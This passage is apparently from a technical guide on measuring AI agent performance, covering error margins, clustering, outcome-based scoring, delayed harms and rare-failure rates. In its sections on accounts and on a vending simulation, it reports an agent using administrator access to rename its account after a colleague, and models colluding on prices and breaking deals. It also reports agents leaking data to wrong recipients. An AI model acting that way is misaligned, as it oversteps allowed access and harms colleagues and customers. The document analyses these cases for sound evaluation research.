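| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 |

They don't recommend 0.5 as the right value, and a heavy penalty may suit a user who cannot tolerate even one very slow program. But a reader of the official ranking would probably not guess that ten tasks largely determine it.

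Smaller changes to the weights often don't change which agent ranks first. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades agents' research reports against two tiers of criteria, and Claude came first under all five weightings that kept both tiers. GLM came first only when the scoring dropped one tier.

### The margin of error of a benchmark average

Chance affects a benchmark average through the choice of tasks and the results of the agent's attempts at them. Milletarì and Kundu derive a margin of error that accounts for both.

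Suppose the benchmark contains M tasks, drawn independently from a larger population, and the agent attempts each one *n* times. Its true success rate on a task is *p*. The pass rate in *n* attempts varies around *p* with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks in the population, so the typical variance within a task is W/n. The true success rates also differ between tasks, and V is the variance of those rates. The two variances add, because lucky attempts are no more likely when the draw of tasks was lucky. Averaging over M independent tasks then divides the sum by M:

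variance of the benchmark average = (V + W/n) / M

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors in either direction. The same reasoning works for pass^k if each task's pass^k replaces its success rate.

More attempts per task shrink W/n but leave V untouched, whereas more tasks shrink both. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, which gives these margins:

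| Tasks | Episodes per task | Total episodes | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±21.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±13.3 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±12.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | ±6.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±4.9 |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent like this on 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, and the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, the precision of a benchmark with 20 times as many tasks.

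Real results show the same limit. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and chance differences between runs produced a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run, which leaves 1.8 points for the choice of tasks (2.1² − 1.0² ≈ 1.8²). Even unlimited reruns would therefore do little to improve an estimate of how the agent performs on unseen tasks.

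The difference between two agents is easier to measure when both attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose agent A passes 66 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 60 of 100. The standard error of the gap would be 6.8 points if they attempted different tasks, but 3.1 points if they attempted the same tasks and their results differed on only ten, with A passing eight of those and B the other two.

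Many leaderboard gaps are too small even for this method to detect. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards fell into at most two statistically distinct tiers, and suggests publishing tiers instead of ranks.

More tasks don't remove every doubt either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model that does well with one scaffold may do badly with another. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

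D / (D + S/a)

where D is the variance between models, S is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and *a* is the number of scaffolds tested. If D and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, the reliability cannot exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability of the model rankings they studied. Someone choosing a complete system can ignore this problem, but someone choosing a model to use in their own software can't.

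### Pupils, classes and the unit of analysis error

The formula for the margin of error assumes that tasks are independent, but 231 of SWE-bench Verified's tasks share one codebase. Researchers running medical and school trials have long dealt with the same problem.

Suppose a researcher assigns a new teaching method to five classes while five others keep their usual lessons, with 25 pupils in each class. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar results because they share a teacher. If the researcher analyses the results as though each of the 250 pupils had been assigned separately, the effect of one excellent teacher can look like 25 independent pieces of evidence. This is a *unit of analysis error*, because the analysis counts pupils even though the trial assigned whole classes. *Cluster randomised trials in the medical literature* explains that this error can make confidence intervals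 too narrow and P values too small, so that chance differences look real.

The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average group size. ICC, the intracluster correlation, is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 if they are identical. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault*, a review of school and college programmes, found nine trials that assigned whole groups but drew conclusions about individuals. It assumed an ICC of 0.10 where a trial had not reported one. With that value, the design effect for classes of 25 is 3.4, so the 250 pupils provide about as much information as 74 independent ones.

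Miller applies the same idea to language models with *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the similarity within groups from the data. For each group, add up how far its scores lie above or below the overall average, and call the total D. With G groups and N scores,

clustered variance = (D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G²) / N²

When scores within a group are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel and each D stays small, but when the scores rise and fall together, the deviations accumulate. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

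Clustering SWE-bench Verified tasks by project would be reasonable in principle, but clustering works well only with many groups. The benchmark has 12 projects, and nearly half the tasks come from one of them, so even the corrected margin of error would be only a rough guide.

### Actions within an episode

Actions are grouped in episodes as pupils are grouped in classes, so their results may not be independent. The pooled accuracy across the shop's ten episodes is 66%, with a margin of error of 8 points if all 145 actions are treated as independent. The clustered margin uses D, the number of correct actions in an episode minus the number expected at the pooled accuracy. Each flawless lookup has a D of 5 × (1 − 0.655), or about 1.7, while the reconciliation has a D of 50 − 65.5, or −15.5. These values give a clustered margin of 22 points. Even that is probably too small, because there are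 only ten episodes and one of them contains most of the actions.

Long episodes make the correction large even when actions are only slightly alike. In the earlier example of clustered errors, an agent made 100 errors in 10,000 actions, with ten errors in each of ten episodes and none in the other 90. The ICC is only about 0.08, but the design effect is 9, so the 10,000 actions provide as much information about the agent's 99% step accuracy as 1,100 independent ones would.

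An evaluator can still report a score per action, but should calculate the margin of error from the units it sampled or assigned independently. These are usually tasks and sometimes whole families of tasks. If a shop compares two agents by randomly assigning each customer to one of them, it should calculate the margin from differences between customers, however many episodes and actions each customer generates.

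## Scoring what happens after the episode ends

Two of the refund agent's 13 passing episodes later led to chargebacks. More tasks, more repeats or a better grader of end states would not have revealed them, because they happened after the episodes ended.

The difference between an end state and an outcome is clearer in software. When an agent finishes fixing a bug, the end state is whether its code passes the tests. The outcome is whether the project's maintainers merge the code, whether it stays in use, and whether somebody later has to repair it.

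### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of software maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

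Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

In the unadjusted figures, the models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, and the gap implies that maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts. That is roughly 37 of every 100 AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human ones.

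The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 18 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would widen to about 30. The gap is real in either case, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points implies.

Some rejected patches passed the tests even though they failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

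METR asked the maintainers not to require new tests with each patch, which favored the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage because a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the percentages may not describe current agents.

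METR also found that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR kept only the models that had led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and the projects had already fixed the bugs. The review therefore shows what maintainers would accept, which is closer to an outcome than a test result is, but nobody used or maintained the code afterwards.

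### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) addresses a similar question about freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from professionals on Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and jewellery designs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that meet this standard.

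When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

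Part of the increase may come from the test conditions. The newer agents worked with a second agent that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. They could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at the launch.

Checking the delivered files would catch only some of the failures. Among the early agents' failed projects, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files and 35.7% were incomplete, but 45.6% were of poor quality. Some faults also appear only when someone tries to use the work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed.

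The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files in the proper software. It tuned the judge to match the human verdicts on four older models, whose automation rates averaged 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

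The human verdicts are predictions, because no client paid for the agents' work or relied on it. Scale Labs also excluded projects that need long-term evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results, and projects that need direct contact with the client. In such projects, the delivered files are especially weak evidence of the eventual result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark and two similar ones to correlate with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

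### Accounts, records and memories

Maintainers and clients judge what they receive, but an agent can also leave behind something they never look at. The agent in the simulated software company, for example, renamed its own chat account after a colleague, Alex Turner, while looking for some code.

The agent could do this because it was logged in as an administrator. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the false name still in place. It was scored as a failure, so the renaming made no difference to the score. But if the agent had then found the code by searching and started the server as instructed, a grader that checked only for the code and the server would have passed the run. The company would have been left with an administrator's account under a colleague's name. Staff might have sent it messages meant for Alex, or blamed Alex for the agent's actions.

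Only two of the agent's actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside it. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's own saved state would not reverse the renaming, because the record belongs to the chat system. They also cite research on current agent software in which restoring an agent can add to the damage, because the agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. A company that wants to undo a bad episode therefore needs a list of every outside change the agent made.

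A false record may cause no harm until somebody relies on it. Suppose the refund agent correctly refunds a cracked kettle but enters it in the stock list as unopened. The customer is satisfied, and the episode passes. Two months later the warehouse sends the kettle to somebody else, who complains. If the shop tracks only the original customer, it will never connect the complaint with the agent. It could do so if each stock entry included the number of the episode that created it.

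A wrong entry in an agent's memory can cause failures in later episodes, because the agent treats it as fact. Wang and colleagues note that an ordinary integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered a stored item, but not that the item is correct. Suppose the agent saves a note that customers have 60 days to return a kettle, although the policy says 30, and then grants 40 late refunds because of it. Counting episodes gives 40 failures, which is the right number for an accountant, but an engineer has only one error to fix, and it occurred in an episode that may have passed.

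Most repeated tests cannot detect this kind of harm, because they restore the starting state before each episode, which erases any false note the agent has saved.

### Agents that must live with their own code

Code that passes tests of its current requirements may still be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) exposes this problem by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and then another three languages. If the agent scattered rules about Python throughout its first version, it has to rewrite much of the program.

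At each checkpoint, the agent receives its earlier files and the new requirements, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The *isolated* score counts checkpoints where the program passes all the new tests, while the *strict* score also requires it to meet every earlier requirement. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the current leaderboard, includes models from late 2026. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of checkpoints:

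| Model and effort setting | Isolated (of 196) | Strict (of 196) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 63 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 62 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 58 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 54 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 50 | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra met the new requirements at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those a feature from an earlier checkpoint did not work correctly, either because the new work had broken it or because the agent had never got it right. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort ranks 12th of 34 entries by the isolated score and second by the strict score, although the strict scores near the top differ by only a few checkpoints.

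Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. They give each function a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. *Structural erosion* is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, both groups weigh 200 and the erosion is 50%.

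Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects from public repositories. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as in the human projects. That ratio is hard to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, whereas two commits sampled from a mature project may differ by only a few lines or be many months apart.

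Erosion is at best an early sign of harm, and one of the benchmark's own experiments casts doubt on how well it predicts that harm. A prompt that told GPT-5.5 to avoid needless code cut its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code were the main cause of later failures, the cleaner programs should have been easier to extend. The benefit may take more checkpoints to appear than the three to eight in each problem, or the effort to write tidy code may have caused new mistakes.

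The share of checkpoints where agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The agents' own earlier code may have caused this drop, but the later requirements may also just be harder. An evaluator could separate these causes by giving an agent the same late checkpoint twice, once on top of its own code and once on top of a well-organized program.

### Maintaining somebody else's project

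*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from code that people wrote. Each task pairs an early version of a real project with a later one, and the agents must change the early version until it passes the later version's tests. The original set had 100 tasks, with an average of 233 days between the two versions. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), the published release now has 226 tasks.

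One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. After each round *i*, aᵢ is the share of the gap between the two versions that the agents have closed, or a negative number if the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start. The final score, called *EvoScore*, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

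A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose agent A closes 60% of the gap in the first of three rounds and then makes no progress, while agent B has closed 20% after the first round, 60% after the second and 90% after the third. A leads by 60% to 57% when γ is 1, but B leads by 71% to 60% when γ is 2. In the actual rankings, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell as γ increased, and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

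Chen and colleagues interpret a rise as a sign of more maintainable code. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the target stays the same throughout. An agent that starts slowly and finishes close to the target will do well with a high γ, even if its code is messy. SlopCodeBench is a better test of maintainability because it keeps adding requirements.

A second measure in SWE-CI, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a previously passing test, is easier to interpret. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. A breakage counts even if the agents repaired it a round later, so the measure reflects the trouble they would cause a team during the work more than the state of the finished code.

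Surface style can also be a misleading guide to maintainability. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that scored better than the human code on a surface-style checker, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index.

### A simulated year in business

A vending machine business exposes different delayed mistakes, such as an order forgotten in March that may leave the machine empty in April. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs such a business for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees. The score is an average over five runs. The second version added complications such as suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Wang and colleagues note that in the original version, every model had some runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got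 stuck in a loop.

An agent's final balance reflects consequences that a list of tests would miss, but it doesn't show which decision caused a loss, and it measures only the owner's interests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A lasting price agreement would have raised the balances at the customers' expense, and scores based on those balances would have improved. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose outcomes count before looking at the results.

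### How long to keep looking

Unlike a simulated year, a real refund has no set end point, so the evaluator must choose an *observation window*, the period after an episode during which its effects still count.

Suppose a shop calls a passing episode harmful if it leads to a chargeback, a justified complaint or a record that somebody has to correct. By the end of day 1, 2% of passing episodes have proved harmful, rising to 5% by day 30 and 9% by day 180. If the agent passes 65% of its episodes, the share of all episodes that passed without known harm is 64% after a day, 62% after a month and 59% after six months. All three figures are correct for the same agent if the shop states the time window.

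The usual mistake is to mix episodes of different ages. Suppose the shop has recorded 1,000 passing episodes, and half of them finished yesterday because business has grown:

| Followed for | Passing episodes | Known to be harmful so far | Harmful by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 200 | 18 | 18 |
| 30 days | 300 | 15 | 27 |
| 1 day | 500 | 10 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 43 (4.3%) | 90 (9%) |

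Dividing all known harms by all episodes gives 4.3%, less than half the six-month rate. The figure would fall further if the shop grew faster, because new episodes count in the denominator immediately but most of their harms appear later. An updated version of the agent would also look much safer even if the update had changed nothing, because its rate after one day would be 2%, compared with 9% for the old version.

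One remedy is to count only episodes the shop has followed for the full 180 days. This gives 18 out of 200, or 9%, but it discards four fifths of the data and leaves a margin of error of about four points.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients join a trial at different times. Their solution is to calculate the risk in each period from everyone still under observation, then combine the periods. Here all 1,000 episodes provide evidence about day 1, and 20 of them proved harmful. Of the 500 followed for at least 30 days, 490 were still harmless after day 1, and 15 of those proved harmful by day 30. Of the 200 followed for 180 days, 190 were still harmless after day 30, and eight of those proved harmful later. The share that stays harmless for six months is therefore

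(980 / 1,000) × (475 / 490) × (182 / 190) = 0.91

which again gives a rate of 9%. This method uses the recent episodes for the periods they have completed. It assumes that recent episodes will turn out like the older ones, which may be false if the agent, the policy or the customers have changed.

It also assumes that the shop would hear about the harm. An angry customer may buy her next kettle elsewhere without ever complaining, and the shop would count her episode as harmless for the whole 180 days.

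When only a few results are missing, an evaluator can report the best and worst cases. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. The automation rate on those projects was 16.1%. If the agent had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still higher than any other model's. If it had passed them all, the rate would have been 23.8%. For the shop, the range is too wide to be useful, because the rate of harm could be anywhere from 4.3% to 82%.

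The right scoring window depends on the harm. For chargebacks, it should last as long as customers can dispute a payment. For code, it may be better to count later changes than days, because badly organized code does no harm while nobody changes it. A false memory can cause harm for as long as the agent keeps it. So 9% is the rate by day 180, and the eventual rate could be higher.

### Are outcomes worth the wait?

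Outcome scores with a six-month window always describe an agent that is at least six months old. If agents' time horizons (the length of task they can finish) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will have tripled by the time the scores arrive. A company that waited for the scores before each update would never use a current model.

Outcomes are also noisy. A shop would need about 2,900 passing episodes from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the six-month rate of harm from 9% to 7%. The judgments behind outcomes vary too. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had previously merged.

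Evaluators can still use outcomes despite both problems, because they don't need them for every version. They can follow a sample and measure how well a faster score predicts what happens later, as METR's review did for the SWE-bench tests. They have to repeat the comparison from time to time, though. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge matched human verdicts on the models used to tune it but overstated the next generation's success by a factor of two to three. Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench offer another shortcut. They can put an agent through months of changing requirements in a few hours, but they reveal only the consequences that their designers built in.

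A more basic objection is that outcomes depend partly on other people's work. Suppose two shops use the same agent, but one employs a bookkeeper who corrects bad refunds each evening before customers notice. That shop might record harm in 1% of passing episodes and the other in 9%. A buyer comparing the two rates would learn how much harm the bookkeeper prevents.

The score should include repair as part of the outcome. If the bookkeeper corrects eight episodes in every hundred, the first shop's agent also has a 9% rate of episodes that caused harm or needed repair. At 15 minutes per correction, the shop spends two hours on repairs for every hundred episodes. That time is useful to know in its own right, and a score based only on the customers' experience would leave it out.

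Luck is easier to deal with. A parcel with the wrong house number sometimes reaches the right person, but over thousands of episodes such accidents happen about equally often to every agent if the agents receive similar requests. In ordinary use, however, the requests often differ from agent to agent.

### The tasks people don't delegate

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word and Excel. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands.

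That percentage covers only the tasks the participants chose to give the agent. In interviews, some said they had avoided sensitive work involving banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also stopped asking for things that had repeatedly gone wrong. After the agent failed at advanced formatting in Word, for example, some participants didn't try similar edits in OneNote.

This kind of learning can raise a success rate without any change in the agent. Suppose someone has 50 easy tasks a week, on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. If she delegates everything, the agent succeeds in 50% of episodes. If she learns to keep 40 of the hard tasks for herself, its success rate rises to 70% (42 of 60), although it completes 8 fewer tasks a week.

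People may trust a better agent with harder work, so its success rate may stay level or fall even as it becomes more useful. A company that compares this year's outcomes with last year's could wrongly conclude that the agent has got worse.

Giving every agent the same requests removes part of the problem. Kodandaram and colleagues reran the participants' commands with four other models, each time in a newly opened program. Claude Sonnet came closest to GPT-5, with 48.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even this comparison may slightly favour GPT-5, because the participants had learned from its failures what not to ask. The commands therefore left out some tasks that GPT-5 did badly and another model might have done well.

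Replaying commands also can't show how an agent would handle the tasks that people kept for themselves. To test this, a company could ask its staff to note a random sample of those tasks, then give the tasks to the agent on a copy of the records. The company could report the agent's success rate on these tasks separately from its rate on the work people already delegate.

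## Rates for rare and severe failures

Some of the blind participants kept banking and passwords away from their agent because a single mistake there can do serious harm. A company that delegates such work needs to know how often severe failures will happen. It can't interpret a rate of "one in 100,000" without knowing what the 100,000 counts, such as actions, episodes, hours or customers. This amount of use in which the failures occurred is called the *exposure*.

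### One error rate in five forms

Suppose a shop's agent makes one severe error, such as paying a stranger, in every 100,000 actions. An episode has 50 actions and lasts six minutes, the shop runs 10,000 episodes a day, and a regular customer contacts the shop 20 times a year.

| Exposure | Severe errors |
|---|---|
| One action | 1 in 100,000 |
| One episode | 1 in 2,000 |
| One hour of the agent's running time | 1 in 200 |
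| One regular customer for a year | 1 in 100 |
| One day at the shop | 5 |

The agent has a step accuracy of 99.999% if it makes no other errors, and it still pays five strangers a day.

Some of these rates also change even when the danger to customers stays the same. If an engineer removes 25 needless lookups from each episode and the agent pays strangers as often as before, the rate per episode stays at 1 in 2,000, but the rate per action doubles to 1 in 50,000. If the agent becomes twice as fast, its rate per hour doubles. The rate per episode is safer to compare across versions, as long as an episode still means one customer's request.

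### Counting only the chances to do harm

Most actions can't do severe harm. Looking up an order, for example, doesn't move any money. An evaluator can therefore divide the number of wrong payments by the total number of payments instead of by the number of all actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

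The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions doesn't show how many episodes contain one. If episodes average 50 actions, that is 0.4 irreversible actions per episode. Those could be spread over 40% of episodes, with one in each, or concentrated in fewer than 1%. Anthropic couldn't tell which, because it couldn't link the actions into episodes.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose ten coding episodes contain 200 calls each, all reversible, while ten customer-service episodes contain four calls each, one of which sends an email. Irreversible actions would make up 0.5% of the calls but occur in half of the episodes. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so this distortion could be large.

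Anthropic treats the 73% estimate for human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The two headline percentages don't show how many irreversible actions ran without supervision, which could be anything from none to all of them.

An agent can also look safe because it never got far enough to do harm. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. In this joint test, the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund, with no attacker involved. One kind of safety criterion requires that an email not reveal somebody's health information. If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the criterion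 "NA" and the institutes left it out of the safety percentage. They also tracked how often this happened, since an agent that rarely reaches the risky step has a safety score based on little evidence.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks that call for one email apiece. Agent A sends ten emails and leaks data in two of them, while agent B sends all 100 and leaks data in five. A leaks less often per task (2% versus 5%) but more often per email sent (20% versus 5%).

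None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. According to *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, one model managed both in 40% of its episodes in Singapore's runs, and the weakest model in none. Baek and colleagues found that agents often completed a task while reading data they didn't need or sending it to the wrong people. A small test will catch failures this common but usually miss rarer ones.

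### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 test episodes without a severe failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of a clean record in *n* episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

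| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 10,000 episodes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

The agent that pays five strangers a day makes a severe error in 1 of every 2,000 episodes on average, so it would get through 300 episodes without one 86% of the time. A clean record over 6,000 episodes would show only that an agent's error rate is probably no higher than 1 in 2,000. A single failure among the 6,000 would raise that limit to about 1 in 1,270. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 4,000 would have only a 22% chance of a clean record over 6,000 episodes, so a shop that requires one will reject many agents that meet its target.

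A vendor can report a lower failure limit by counting actions instead of episodes, but the evidence is no stronger. At 50 actions per episode, 300 clean episodes contain 15,000 clean actions, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 failure in 5,000 actions. Multiplying that by 50 gives 1% per episode, the same limit the rule gives for 300 clean episodes.

The action rate causes harm when someone applies it elsewhere. For a simpler service with ten actions per episode, the vendor could multiply 1 in 5,000 by ten and promise a limit of 0.2%. This assumes every action was an independent chance to fail. If the only dangerous action is the refund, and each episode has one, then the test contained only 300 chances to fail, because the other 14,700 actions provide no evidence about refunds. The limit for the simpler service is then still 1%.

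Counting episodes can overstate the evidence too. Suppose the 300 episodes were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent pays the wrong person whenever two customers share a name. Repeating a task in which nobody shares a name will never reveal the error. For failures like this, the evaluator has only 30 observations, so the limit is about 10%.

Clustered standard errors don't help here, because when nothing has failed, all the results are the same and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The evaluator has to judge how a severe failure would arise and choose the unit accordingly. When that is unclear, using the task as the unit is the cautious choice.

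### Failures per demand and per flight hour

Industries with long experience of rare failures state their reliability targets per unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation or an occasion on which a system has to work. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses both units. For an emergency shutdown system that has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits failures per demand, meaning per occasion on which the system has to work. For a system that acts more often, or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 4, the strictest of the standard's four levels, the limits are one failure in 10,000 demands or one in 100 million hours.

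Rabanser and colleagues compare several industries and list SIL 4 as requiring a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but they don't say whether this is per demand or per hour. That figure would be ten times stricter than the standard's limit per demand, but a thousand times looser than its limit per hour.

The target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and set lower target probabilities for the more severe classes. By the rule of three, demonstrating the catastrophic target directly would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual systems. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a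 given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

Stricter limits for worse failures carry over easily to agents. So does a failure rate per demand, since a refund request is a demand on the agent. A rate per hour fits less well because agents work at very different speeds.

Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems is riskier, because a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Ordinary software is a better backup. Suppose the agent attempts an excessive refund in 1 in 2,000 episodes, and a separate program that caps refunds at the price paid misses 1 in 1,000 of these attempts. An excessive refund then gets through once every 2 million episodes. This estimate is wrong if the agent can also edit the recorded price.

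Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents. It requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they consider all three ill-defined in this setting. An agent may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing.

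This is a good reason to distrust any single failure rate for a general-purpose agent, but it is less of an obstacle to estimating the rate of one dangerous action in one business. "The money went to someone other than the buyer" is a clear definition of failure, and a shop's records show what refund requests it receives. Keeping conditions fixed is the hardest part. After a model update, the 6,000 clean episodes come from the old version, and the shop has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

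### One score for mild and grave violations

Most logs contain far more mild violations than grave ones, and Rabanser and colleagues combine them in a safety score. A language model looks for broken rules in each task and grades their severity. A task with violations gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

compliance = share of tasks without a violation

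harm score = 1 − average weight of the tasks with a violation

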